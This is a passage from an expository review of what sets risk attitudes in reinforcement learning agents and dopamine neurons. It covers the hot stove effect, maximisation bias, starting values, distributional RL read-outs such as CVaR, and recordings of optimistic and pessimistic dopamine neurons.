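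DellaVigna and LiCalzi describe a learner that avoids the effect. It picks whichever gamble is most likely to meet a target equal to the average of its past payoffs. At any moment it is risk-averse about gambles that average above the target and risk-seeking about those that average below it, yet its choices converge to the gamble with the highest average. But it knows the odds of every gamble from the start and learns only its target, so it has no estimates of the gambles that could go uncorrected. The result also requires symmetric payoffs.

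*Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021) showed how severe the effect can be in a standard algorithm. One option always paid 0, and the other paid 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5. One hundred Q-learners started with correct value estimates and gradually explored less. All of them eventually settled on the option that paid nothing. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) notes that a very small learning rate makes this outcome rare unless the two options' average payoffs are close, but also slows learning.

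Vivanti's remedy was to add zero-mean noise to the rewards of the predictable option, after which most agents ended up choosing the better option. But adding noise would be a poor test of whether unequal learning rates caused the caution. Unequal rates bias two options with the same spread equally, so the noise would reduce the caution whether or not they were the cause.

An agent with equal learning rates can also come to prefer an unpredictable option. In *A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds*, Larchenko, Osinenko and colleagues (2021) trained agents to cross a 10-by-10 grid as quickly as possible. One route was predictable and took 18 steps. The other was slower on average because it passed through a region that added random moves. With a learning rate of about 0.09, nearly all the agents that reached the goal took the noisy route. With rates above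 0.4, most took the predictable one after 300,000 steps of training. The agents always learned at the same rate from gains and penalties (an asymmetry ratio of 0.5), so changing the size of that rate was enough to make them look reckless or cautious.

Larchenko and colleagues think that the random moves made agents explore the noisy region more, so their policies tended to settle there. The preference faded very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the strongest noise, agents needed 5 million steps to switch to the predictable route. Agents that moved entirely at random during training learned a similar policy in 50,000 steps.

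Exploration may also affect the risk attitudes of larger agents. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained five agents with memory, each with a different built-in risk setting, to choose between a certain and a risky option. The agent set to be risk-neutral came out slightly risk-averse. The researchers suspected that the noisy exploration used in training was the cause, but they did not test this.

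### Showing the agent what it missed

If the agent also sees what the machine would have paid on the rounds when it took the sure money, it updates its estimate every round. The softmax agent then picks the machine 50 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. Forcing the agent to sample both options on a fixed schedule also prevents the hot stove effect. With either change, an agent whose α− is twice its α+ still learns a value of 13.3¢ for a machine worth 20¢.

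The evidence from people is less clear. Fujikawa had 42 students choose 400 times between a sure 3 points and an 80 percent chance of 4 points, showing them only the payout of the option they chose. The gamble pays more on average, but they chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Fujikawa attributes the result to two opposing effects. The hot stove effect pushes people away from the gamble, while a tendency to rely on small samples, in which payouts of zero seldom appear, draws them towards it. Individual students also varied widely. Eight chose the gamble 14 times or fewer, and two of those never tried it, so a bad outcome from the gamble can't explain why they avoided it.

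*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared feedback conditions in a task where an option either improved or got worse. People who saw only their own payouts chose the better option 44 percent of the time after an improvement and 67 percent after a decline, a gap of 23 points. The gap was 12 points for people who saw both options' payouts, who chose the better option 52 and 64 percent of the time. Missing information can therefore explain only part of people's slowness to notice an improvement.

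Feedback can also change how much risk people take before they learn anything from it. In seven experiments with fully described gambles, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026, *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*) found that people took more risks when they would see outcomes. When people knew in advance that feedback was coming, the difference appeared on the first trial. They suggest that the cause is curiosity when people see only the outcome of the option they chose, and anticipated regret when they see the outcomes of both options (full feedback). So if a person takes more risks under full feedback, that isn't necessarily because it removed a hot stove effect. Full feedback is a cleaner test for that effect in a simple program that only updates estimates.

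### Maximisation bias

Q-learning overestimates values because it updates towards the highest of several noisy estimates. This maximisation bias occurs even when each estimate is right on average.

Suppose a door leads to a room with two machines that each pay 0¢ or 40¢ with equal probability, and the agent has pulled each one twice. Each machine's average is 0¢, 20¢ or 40¢, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The higher of the two averages has an expected value of 27.5¢, although the room is worth only 20¢. About 44 percent of such agents have an average of 40¢ for at least one machine, and they would turn down a sure 25¢ to enter. With ten machines pulled twice each, the expected value of the highest average is 38.9¢. With two machines pulled four times each, it is 25.5¢.

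The bias favours situations that offer many noisy, little-tested options, which can look like risk-seeking. It does not arise in a one-step choice between a single machine and a sure sum, because that update takes no maximum. It also tends to shrink when the agent can act on its mistake. An agent that overrates the room will enter it, receive less than it predicted, and lower its estimate. With a fixed learning rate, though, the estimates keep fluctuating and stay somewhat inflated.

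Double Q-learning uses separate estimates to choose an action and to value it. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and each experience updates only one of them. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest estimate in A for the next situation, but uses B's estimate of that action's value. The roles swap when it updates B. In the room with two machines, the agent may choose a machine because it was lucky in the pulls used to update A, but B's estimate of that machine comes from other pulls, so it still averages 20¢. If the machines differ, the method slightly underestimates the room's value. For example, if one machine is worth 20¢ and the other 30¢, and the better one has the higher estimate in A 80 percent of the time, the estimate of the room's value averages 28¢ instead of 30¢.

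Double Q-learning had no advantage in Larchenko and colleagues' grid, which makes sense if the preference for the noisy route came mainly from exploration rather than from the maximum in the Q-learning update.

TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous control tasks such as robot movement, goes further. It trains two critics, which are networks that estimate the value of actions, and learns from the lower of their two estimates. This can reduce the estimate too much. If each critic's estimate comes from two separate pulls of one 0¢/40¢ machine, the lower estimate averages 12.5¢, well below the true 20¢. The highest of these lowered estimates averages 18.6¢ in a room with two such machines and 29.5¢ in a room with ten. So the same rule is too pessimistic when there are few options and still too optimistic when there are many. Real critics usually learn from the same stored experience, so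 their estimates differ less than in this example and the reduction is smaller.

The reduction is largest where the critics disagree most, which tends to be on noisy or rarely tried actions. It can therefore make an agent risk-averse even when its learning rates are equal. The hot stove effect can then preserve the error, because the agent avoids the actions that would correct it.

Taking the minimum over critics differs from taking it over actions. Mahajan and Seymour describe a form of Q-learning that values the next situation as a weighted average of the values of its best and worst actions. If those are worth 20¢ and −10¢ and the worst gets a weight of 0.25, the situation is worth 12.5¢. This rule makes the agent pessimistic about its own future choices, even when every estimate is exact. Psychiatric researchers have used it to model anxiety, because it spreads fear to situations far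 from any actual threat.

Vivanti proposes another source of caution in deep agents: value networks may drift towards predictable options because their prediction errors are smaller there. In the experiment, errors were smaller for agents that chose the predictable option. But the usual training update reduces the network's error on payouts already collected, regardless of which payouts the agent will collect next, so smaller errors on the predictable option are weak evidence that training pushes the network towards it.

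### Starting values

Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 60¢ for both the machine and the sure 18¢. Every payout is lower than the agent expects, so whichever option it tries drops below the other, and it keeps switching. With a learning rate of 0.2, the agent must take the sure money 14 times before its estimate of that option falls below 20¢. High starting estimates therefore make an agent explore for a while, even if it always picks the option with the highest estimate. Once their effect wears off, a run of plays that pay nothing can make the agent abandon the machine, as before.

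If both estimates start at zero instead, the agent keeps choosing the first option that pays anything. If it breaks ties at random, it has a two-thirds chance of settling on the sure 18¢ and a one-third chance of settling on the machine, and it never learns what the other option is worth. Most agents therefore avoid the gamble because the sure option always pays on the first try, though an observer might infer risk aversion. Evolutionary simulations in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* showed the same problem, and when the risky option was better and payoffs were mostly positive, selection favoured agents that chose more randomly.

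A starting value of zero is too low when every payout is a gain and too high when every payout is a loss. The same agent will therefore explore more in a task with penalties than in one with rewards, even though it learns from both in the same way. Random starting values create a similar problem. Vivanti and colleagues estimate that about half of agents initially rate the predictable option higher and may then keep choosing it.

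Designers can also use low starting values to keep an agent away from danger before it has learned anything. Mahajan and Seymour compare this to animals' fear of the unfamiliar, and warn that such caution may carry over to situations where it is no longer appropriate. In studies of people, researchers who assume the wrong starting values can wrongly infer unequal learning rates.

At a learning rate of 0.2, the starting value keeps 11 percent of its weight after ten pulls, while an agent that takes a plain average discards it after the first pull. In both cases the starting value fades only when the agent pulls, so an agent that never tries a machine keeps its starting value for that machine indefinitely.

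Unequal learning rates, by contrast, bias the value of a one-step gamble however many payouts the agent sees and however evenly it samples.

| Cause (with equal learning rates) | Direction | Does it fade with more data? | What would tell it apart from unequal learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot stove effect | Usually cautious; can be risk-seeking if large losses are rare | Yes for plain averages, if sampling continues; not at a fixed learning rate | The bias disappears when the agent sees every option's payouts or samples on a fixed schedule |
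| Exploration helped by noise | Towards noisy routes at low learning rates | Yes, but sometimes only after millions of steps | Fully random exploration in training removes the preference much sooner |
| Maximisation bias | Towards situations with many noisy options | Yes, as the estimates become precise | The bias disappears when only one action is available in the next situation |
| Lower of two critics | Away from noisy or rarely tried actions | Yes, as the critics come to agree | On a one-step gamble with forced sampling, each critic is right on average and only the minimum is low |
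| Low starting values | Towards whatever pays first, often the sure option | Only for options the agent keeps trying | Retraining from higher starting values changes the choices |
| High starting values | Towards trying everything, including gambles | Yes | The extra exploration stops once the agent has tried each option enough |

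## What sets the risk attitude of an agent that learns a whole distribution of outcomes?

In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent keeps many estimates of the same return, which is the total discounted reward from a situation onwards. It can get them by running several asymmetric learners side by side, each with its own asymmetry ratio. Dopamine neurons may be arranged this way too. The more pessimistic a learner is, the lower its estimate settles, so the estimates together describe how widely the outcomes vary. Most of the estimates are biased, but the agent's choices depend on how it combines them, so the choices need not be biased.

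### Five learners on one machine

Suppose an agent has five learners, or channels, with asymmetry ratios of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and all five learn from the same 0¢/40¢ machine. When the two outcomes are equally likely, a channel with ratio τ learns a value of 40τ cents, so the five channels settle at 4¢, 12¢, 20¢, 28¢ and 36¢. Their average is 20¢, the machine's true average. An agent that acts on this average is risk-neutral towards the machine, although four of its five channels undervalue or overvalue it.

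If the agent loses its two optimistic channels, the other three average 12¢, so it would turn down the machine for a sure 13¢. The remaining channels keep the same learning rates and estimates. The agent becomes cautious only because it still takes a plain average of the channels it has left. If it had always acted on the 0.5 channel alone, the loss would not have affected its choice. Botvinick and colleagues' theory of depression starts from a loss of this kind.

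The average of the channels equals the true average here only because the gamble is symmetric. A one-in-ten chance of 200¢ is also worth 20¢, but the five channels settle at 2.4¢, 9.1¢, 20¢, 41.2¢ and 100¢, which average 34.5¢. The machine that pays 24¢ nine times in ten and otherwise takes 16¢ is worth 20¢ too, but its channels average 17.1¢. The 0.5 channel settles at the true average of 20¢ for all three machines. An agent that averages all five channels, however, overvalues rare large wins and undervalues gambles with rare large losses, even though its ratios are balanced around 0.5.

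### Moving by the size of an error or by its sign

These five channels learn expectiles, but many distributional agents learn quantiles instead. The τ-quantile is the value that a share τ of outcomes falls below, so the 0.5 quantile is the median. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, gave a TD rule for learning quantiles. For a one-step gamble it reads

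V ← V + ατ if the payout is at least V

V ← V − α(1 − τ) if the payout is below V

An expectile channel multiplies the same two weights by the size of the prediction error, while a quantile channel uses only the error's sign. A win of 40¢ and a win of 4,000¢ therefore move the quantile channel equally far if both exceed its estimate V. V stops drifting when a share τ of payouts lies below it.

At the 0¢/40¢ machine, a quantile channel with a τ of 0.3 and an α of 1¢ rises by 0.3¢ after a win and falls by 0.7¢ after a blank, wherever it is between the two payouts. It therefore loses 0.2¢ per pull on average until it reaches 0¢. The 0.1 channel also ends there, and the 0.7 and 0.9 channels end near 40¢. The 0.5 channel wanders because any value between 0¢ and 40¢ splits the payouts evenly. Quantile channels therefore mostly settle on payouts the machine makes, unlike the expectile channels,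 which settle on values it never pays.

An agent that ignores the size of errors can easily miss rare outcomes. If a machine pays 400¢ one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, all five quantile channels settle at 0¢, and the agent values the machine at 0¢ instead of 20¢. It would also assign a value of 0¢ to a machine that takes 400¢ one time in twenty. More channels reduce the problem. QR-DQN, the deep agent that the 2017 paper introduced, learns 200 quantiles for each action. The lowest is the 0.25 percent quantile, so a disaster has to be rarer than about 1 in 400 for all 200 quantiles to miss it.

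The better-scoring version of QR-DQN mixes the expectile and quantile rules. Its steps are proportional to the error when the error is smaller than 1, as for an expectile, and have a fixed size for larger errors, as for a quantile. Its channels therefore settle somewhere between expectiles and quantiles, depending on the scale of the rewards.

### Turning many estimates into one choice

The read-out is the rule that turns an option's estimates into the single value the agent acts on. QR-DQN takes the plain average of its quantiles. Unlike expectiles, evenly spaced quantiles average to the mean as their number grows, even for lopsided gambles, so this read-out is close to risk-neutral. Learning the distribution evidently still improved performance, though not by making the agent cautious or bold. In 2017 QR-DQN reached a median score of 211 percent of human level on 57 Atari games, against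 79 percent for DQN, which learns one estimate per action.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made the read-out adjustable. Their network takes τ as an input and outputs the corresponding quantile. To value an action, the agent draws 32 values of τ between 0 and 1 and averages the network's outputs. If it draws them evenly, it estimates the mean. Drawing low values more often makes it cautious, and drawing high values more often makes it bold. In symbols, the agent maximises

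Q_β = E[Z(β(τ))]

where τ is uniform between 0 and 1, Z(τ) is the τ-quantile of the return, and β is an increasing function that shifts the draws up or down. Economists call a value of this kind a distortion risk measure, because it is an average under distorted probabilities.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, is the special case β(τ) = cτ, where c is the CVaR level. The agent draws only from the lowest fraction c of quantiles. For the 0¢/40¢ machine, the worst 75 of 100 typical pulls are 50 blanks and 25 wins, so the CVaR at a level of 0.75 is their average, 13.3¢. At a level of 1, CVaR is the mean, and at 0 it is the worst possible outcome (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025). When a network predicts costs instead of rewards, the worst outcomes are in the upper tail, so the agent in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse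 Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws from the top quantiles.

A read-out can favour risk without using quantiles. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that scoring an agent by the best of n samples is also a distortion risk measure that favours high returns. At the 0¢/40¢ machine, the better of two pulls averages 30¢, compared with 20¢ for a single pull.

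The table compares read-outs on three machines, each worth 20¢. The CVaR and best-of-two rows are for an agent that has learned the distribution exactly.

| Read-out | Even chance of 0¢ or 40¢ | One-in-ten chance of 200¢ | 24¢ nine times in ten, otherwise −16¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 expectile channel alone | 20.0¢ | 20.0¢ | 20.0¢ |
| Average of all five expectile channels | 20.0¢ | 34.5¢ | 17.1¢ |
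| Average of the three lowest expectile channels | 12.0¢ | 10.5¢ | 13.3¢ |
| CVaR at a level of 0.75 | 13.3¢ | 0.0¢ | 18.7¢ |
| Better of two pulls | 30.0¢ | 38.0¢ | 23.6¢ |
| For comparison: one learner with α− twice α+ | 13.3¢ | 10.5¢ | 16.7¢ |

The CVaR agent and the single pessimistic learner value the first machine identically, so a test that used only even gambles could not show whether an agent's caution came from its learning rates or its read-out. Their values for the second machine clearly differ. The CVaR agent values it at zero because the prize lies entirely in the part of the distribution it ignores.

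Dabney and colleagues point out in both papers that the learned distribution captures randomness in the outcomes but not uncertainty about the estimates. An agent that acts on the lower tail is therefore wary of a machine it knows to be variable, but not necessarily of one it has hardly tried. Acting on the lower tail also doesn't prevent the hot stove effect, because all the channels for a machine stop updating when the agent stops pulling it.

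### Passing a distribution back through several steps

In a task with several steps, the channels have to learn from the estimates for the next situation. Distributional agents treat those estimates as a set of possible outcomes, and every channel learns from the whole set. If each channel learned only from its counterpart in the next situation, its bias would compound, as it did for the single learner in the two-flip game.

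Treating the channels' values as equally likely payouts works reasonably well for quantiles but fails for expectiles. Suppose a door pays nothing and leads to the 0¢/40¢ machine, with no discounting. Going through the door is as risky as playing the machine, so the door's five expectile channels should also settle at 4¢, 12¢, 20¢, 28¢ and 36¢. But if they treat those five numbers as equally likely payouts, they learn about a gamble that never pays less than 4¢ or more than 36¢, and they settle at 10.2¢, 15.8¢, 20¢, 24.2¢ and 29.8¢. At a second door in front of the first, the channels span only 13.9¢ to 26.1¢. With enough doors before the machine, every channel at the outermost door is at 20¢, and the agent has lost all information about the risk. An agent that averages its three lowest channels would value the machine at 12¢ and the first door at 15.3¢, so it would become less cautious as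 the gamble got further away.

Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found this collapse in practice and traced it to an update that treats each expectile, a statistic summarising a distribution, as if it were a sample outcome. To fix this, they have the agent search, before each update, for a set of outcomes whose expectiles match its current estimates for the next situation. For the machine, equal numbers of 0¢ and 40¢ outcomes match all five estimates exactly. The agent then discounts these outcomes, adds the reward, and uses the results to update the door's channels.

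Without the extra step, the spread of the estimates collapsed on a chain of 15 situations, and the errors grew with the distance to the goal and the number of expectiles. The errors stayed low with the step. On the 57 Atari games, a deep agent with 11 expectiles and the extra step had a substantially higher mean score than either QR-DQN with 200 quantiles or an agent with 201 expectiles and no extra step.

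Rowland and colleagues suspect that part of this advantage arises because expectile agents learn the mean exactly, through the 0.5 expectile, while quantile agents only approximate it. In their small example, one path led to payoffs with a long upper tail and the other to payoffs with a long lower tail. The quantile agent missed the tails and chose the path with the lower average. An agent that acts on its estimate of the mean can therefore still misjudge gambles with rare extreme outcomes. They also proved that, within a broad class of statistics, only moments (such as the mean and the mean square) can be passed from later states to earlier ones without error. For quantiles, their bound on the average error halves when the number of quantiles doubles.

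### Cautious and bold agents on Atari

Dabney and colleagues tried several read-outs of the implicit quantile network on six Atari games. The cautious agents scored much higher than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious of them, which acted on CVaR at a level of 0.1, lost some performance on two other games. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the risk-neutral one on three of the six games. A read-out modelled on how people weight probabilities made almost no difference.

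The researchers could not explain why caution helped, though they mention the possibility that it keeps the agent alive for longer, which in many games leads to more reward. The scores are ordinary averages, so they show whether caution improved performance but are weak evidence of how cautious the agents were. The experiment also changed more than the read-out, because each agent used its risk measure during training, both to choose actions and to pick the next action in its learning targets. The agents therefore collected different experience and learned different distributions.

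### Caution at each step and caution over an episode

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that sampling quantiles unevenly yields policies that maximise the chosen risk measure. This is true for a single gamble, but over several steps, applying the measure to the remaining return at each decision can produce an unintended policy.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to maximise CVaR at a level of 0.5 over a whole episode, which means maximising the average of the worst half of its total returns. Each episode starts with a coin flip that pays 100¢ for heads and nothing for tails. The agent then chooses between a sure 20¢ and an even chance of 0¢ or 60¢. Episodes that start with tails are always the worst half, so after tails the agent should choose the option with the higher average, which is the gamble at 30¢. After heads, its choice doesn't affect the worst half.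 But an agent that recalculates CVaR after tails looks only at the worst half of the remaining outcomes, so it values the gamble at 0¢ and takes the sure 20¢. Its worst half of episodes then averages 20¢ instead of 30¢, because it adjusts for risk again when tails has already put it in the worst half.

This agent does not follow the dynamic version of CVaR either. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that dynamic CVaR at a level of 0.5 assumes the worst half of transitions at each step. In a game that pays 100¢ unless two coins in a row land tails, a dynamic agent assumes tails both times and values the game at 0¢. A distributional agent uses the distribution of final payouts, where half of the worst half are wins, so it values the game at 50¢. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*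 (2024) reports that Lim and Malik (2022) used counterexamples to prove that choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step need not converge to the best policy under either static or dynamic CVaR.

Under the whole-episode goal, the best plan before the coin flip is to gamble after tails, but an agent that reconsiders after tails, with the same CVaR level, would rather take the sure money. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as time inconsistency, which is one reason some researchers prefer dynamic measures. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, also looked for time-consistent alternatives to CVaR, as models of human and animal planning. By contrast, *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) argues that people care more about the overall risk of a decision process, and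 that fields such as finance and medicine mostly evaluate it that way.

To pursue the whole-episode goal, an agent has to remember what it has earned so far. CVaR at a level of c can be written as

CVaR = max over η of { η − E[(η − X)+] / c }

where X is the total return and η is a threshold. Once η is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below η, which is an ordinary learning problem if it knows how much it has already collected. In the coin example, η can be 60¢. After tails, the sure 20¢ leaves a shortfall of 40¢ and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 30¢, so the agent gambles. After heads it is already past the threshold.

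Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, built a deep agent that receives this running total, which they call stock, as an extra input. In one small grid, a safe exit gave a reward of 1, and a risky exit gave 3 but was surrounded by cells that gave a penalty of 2 half of the time. The risky exit was better on average. The researchers ran each trained agent at several CVaR levels by changing its starting stock. At low levels the agent went to the safe exit, and as the level rose it chose the risky one more often. The network's weights stayed the same, so here the read-out alone changed the risk attitude. This control was imperfect, because errors in choosing the starting stock sometimes left the agent with no preference between actions, and it then wandered and got no reward. *Preference-Augmented Distributional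 Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) trains an implicit quantile network under a range of risk preferences, also with the aim of getting many risk attitudes from one network.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, made each step's reward the change in the shortfall, so the agent gets feedback throughout the episode. In the older formulation, it learns how it did only at the end. They proved that their Q-learning algorithm converges with probability one under standard conditions, for agents that store a separate estimate for every case. In a simulated terrain where each step carried a penalty of 1 and each crater a penalty of 10, a single training run produced policies for every CVaR level. The lower the level, the more the agent preferred a longer route with fewer craters.

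How much the per-step shortcut lowers returns in practice seems to depend on the task and the level. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) compared it with two whole-episode methods in a simulated trading task. At a level of 0.5, the worst half of returns averaged 0.14 for the per-step agent, against 0.27 and 0.28 for the others. At a level of 0.2, the per-step agent did about as well as the others on the worst fifth of returns (−0.17, against −0.21 and −0.27), but its overall average was lower, at 0.40 against 0.56 and 0.64.

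An agent trained on the right objective can still fail to learn the intended risk attitude. In a windy version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, Moghimi and Ku used the same algorithm to train one agent to maximise its average return and another to maximise the average of its worst half of returns. The first agent scored higher even on the worst half, with 10.2 against 4.1. The difference could be chance, since results varied by about 13 points between training runs. Another plausible explanation is that an agent that attends only to bad outcomes learns little from good ones, a problem known as blindness to success. A third agent, which gave equal weight to its overall average and the average of its worst fifth, scored highest on the worst half, with 14.2.

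## Do dopamine neurons weigh good and bad surprises unequally?

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire slowly and steadily at rest. When an animal gets more than it expected, they fire a short burst, and when it gets less, they pause. In recordings that Botvinick and colleagues reproduce, animals received drops of juice of unpredictable size. The neurons' average firing rose with the size of the drop and dipped below the resting rate when the drop was smaller than average. In another task, a cue signaled how likely juice was. The more likely juice was, the less the neurons responded when it came and the more strongly they paused when it didn't. Both patterns match the prediction error of TD learning.

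Recent experiments support the prediction-error account of dopamine, which some researchers have disputed. Qian, Burrell and colleagues varied the link between cues and rewards, and found that dopamine tracked prediction errors once they allowed for what the animals believed about the task, according to the commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025). In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine axons, the fibres that carry the signal to its targets. Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that their finding strengthens the account.

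If dopamine carries the prediction error, a brain could learn unequally from good and bad surprises in two ways. Dopamine neurons could respond more strongly to errors of one sign, or the cells that receive the dopamine could learn more from bursts than from pauses. Recordings of dopamine neurons would reveal unequal responses but could miss unequal learning in the receiving cells.

### Is there enough room to signal a bad surprise?

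Suppose a dopamine neuron fires five times a second at rest. A good surprise can raise its rate to 25 spikes a second, but a bad one can only lower it to zero. Over 0.4 seconds, the burst adds eight spikes, while a complete pause removes only two. If learning depended on the number of spikes added or removed, all large disappointments would have the same effect, and α− would be smaller than α+. Animals would then overvalue gambles simply because their dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest.

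A pause in firing can last longer even if it can't get deeper, so its length could signal the size of the disappointment. The cells that receive the dopamine may also be more sensitive to pauses than to bursts. Most dopamine from these neurons goes to the striatum, whose cells carry one of two main types of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, explain that D2 receptors bind dopamine much more tightly. At normal dopamine levels, most D2 receptors are therefore occupied and most D1 receptors are empty, so a burst can fill many D1 receptors and a pause can empty many D2 receptors. In behaving animals, bursts trigger signalling inside D1 cells and pauses trigger it inside D2 cells. A loss of two spikes could therefore affect learning as much as a gain of eight.

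*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) compared the resting firing rates of about 40 neurons in mice with how unequally each neuron responded to good and bad surprises. If neurons favoured good surprises because firing rates cannot fall below zero, those with the lowest resting rates should favour them most. The study found no significant relationship (R = 0.18, P = 0.29). A sample of that size could miss a weak effect, but the result counts against the floor at zero as the main cause of differences between neurons.

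### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Dabney and colleagues asked whether dopamine neurons resemble the channels of a distributional agent, each with its own asymmetry ratio. They reanalysed recordings from the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine neurons. In one task, mice received a drop of water in one of seven sizes, chosen at random: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres. If every neuron compared the drop with the average size, 5.6 microlitres, a 5-microlitre drop would be slightly worse than expected for all of them. If the neurons instead behaved like channels, one with a ratio of 0.25 would settle on an expectation of 3.2 microlitres and one with a ratio of 0.75 on 9.0, so the same drop would be a good surprise for the first and a bad surprise for the second.

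The recorded neurons differed in this way. In response to the 5-microlitre drop, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. For each neuron, Dabney and colleagues estimated a reversal point, the drop size at which its response changes from a pause to a burst. Some neurons reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. To check whether these differences were just noise, the researchers split each neuron's trials into random halves and estimated the reversal point in each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.58. Responses also differed within a single mouse. In the animal with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired more in response to the 5-microlitre drop and 5 fired less.

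In the other task, the drop was always the same size, and an odour signalled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of getting it. A channel that weighs good and bad surprises equally places the 50 percent odour halfway between the other two. A channel with a ratio of 0.75 places it 70 percent of the way from the 10 percent odour to the 90 percent odour, and one with a ratio of 0.25 places it 30 percent of the way. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic about the 50 percent odour and 9 were significantly pessimistic. Dabney and colleagues would expect about 3 significant results by chance. This test compared each neuron with the average of all the neurons, so it shows that they differ from each other but not whether the group as a whole leans one way. Comparing each neuron's response to the 50 percent odour with the midpoint of its responses to the other two gave the same pattern.

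Similar differences appeared among neighbouring neurons that release GABA, an inhibitory chemical, and that probably supply dopamine neurons with their reward predictions. In one mouse, 12 of 36 such neurons were optimistic and 11 were pessimistic. A distributional agent needs this variation in expectations as well as in errors.

Dabney and colleagues then measured each neuron's asymmetry ratio by fitting one line to its responses above the reversal point and another to its responses below it. A neuron whose line is three times as steep above as below has a ratio of 0.75. Neurons with higher ratios also had higher reversal points, as the theory predicts. To keep measurement error from creating this link, they estimated the ratio from one half of the trials and the reversal point from the other. They could also reconstruct the approximate shape of the reward distribution, including several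 of its peaks, by treating the reversal points and ratios as a set of expectiles.

The average ratio was 0.48. An agent that learned with that ratio would value the 0¢/40¢ machine at 19.2¢, so the recorded neurons, on average, weighed good and bad surprises almost equally. However, Dabney and colleagues fitted the lines after converting drop sizes to a scale of subjective value, which they estimated from how dopamine responses grow with reward size. Such a scale tends to make the average response look like a straight line, which pushes the average ratio towards 0.5.

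Romero Pinto and Uchida's analysis of other mice avoids this problem, because every reward was the same size and only its probability varied. The ratios again ranged widely between 0 and 1, with no overall bias. So individual dopamine neurons do weigh good and bad surprises unequally, but some give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones, and these differences roughly cancel out.

### Could something else explain the differences?

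Dabney and colleagues recorded most of the neurons on different days, so differences between neurons might have reflected how much reward the mouse expected that day. They checked this by measuring how much the mice licked in anticipation of a reward. Licking rose and fell with dopamine firing from trial to trial, but it did not predict which neurons were optimistic. Four neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed in their responses to the 50 percent odour.

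They simulated several other explanations. In one, all neurons compute the same prediction error, but each adds its own constant to it. The reversal points then differ reliably between neurons, as in the recordings, but neurons with higher reversal points have lower asymmetry ratios, the opposite of what the recordings showed. In another, all neurons have the same expectation and differ only in how they scale good and bad surprises. The analysis can then wrongly detect different reversal points, but the positive link between asymmetry ratio and reversal point doesn't appear.

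Fitting straight lines to the responses is a more serious problem. If a neuron's response levels off for large rewards, the fits can show a positive link even when none exists. Dabney and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with curves that level off, and the link remained.

These checks rule out the specific alternatives tested. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, note that other researchers have since proposed different accounts of the same recordings, and that some question whether the brain represents a distribution of rewards at all.

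Other recordings suggest that dopamine neurons differ in more than their optimism. Sousa, Paton and colleagues studied whether the neurons also differ in sensitivity to other features of future rewards (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025). Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded 52 dopamine neurons in mice that had learned that a tone always led to a reward. Sixteen neurons encoded the reward and 17 encoded licking, with some overlap, while 20 encoded none of the features the study examined.

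Avvisati and colleagues also found that neurons probably connected to the outer side of the striatum kept responding to the fully predicted reward. They modelled these neurons as a population that underestimates rewards. But unequal learning rates don't distort the learned value of a reward that always arrives, so the continued response needs another explanation, such as incomplete learning or a signal related to movement.

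### Stronger firing and faster learning

A neuron that fires twice as strongly for good surprises may not make the animal learn twice as much from them, because the receiving cells could compensate. Dabney and colleagues measured firing in well-trained mice, so they could not observe how fast the reward estimates underlying that firing changed.

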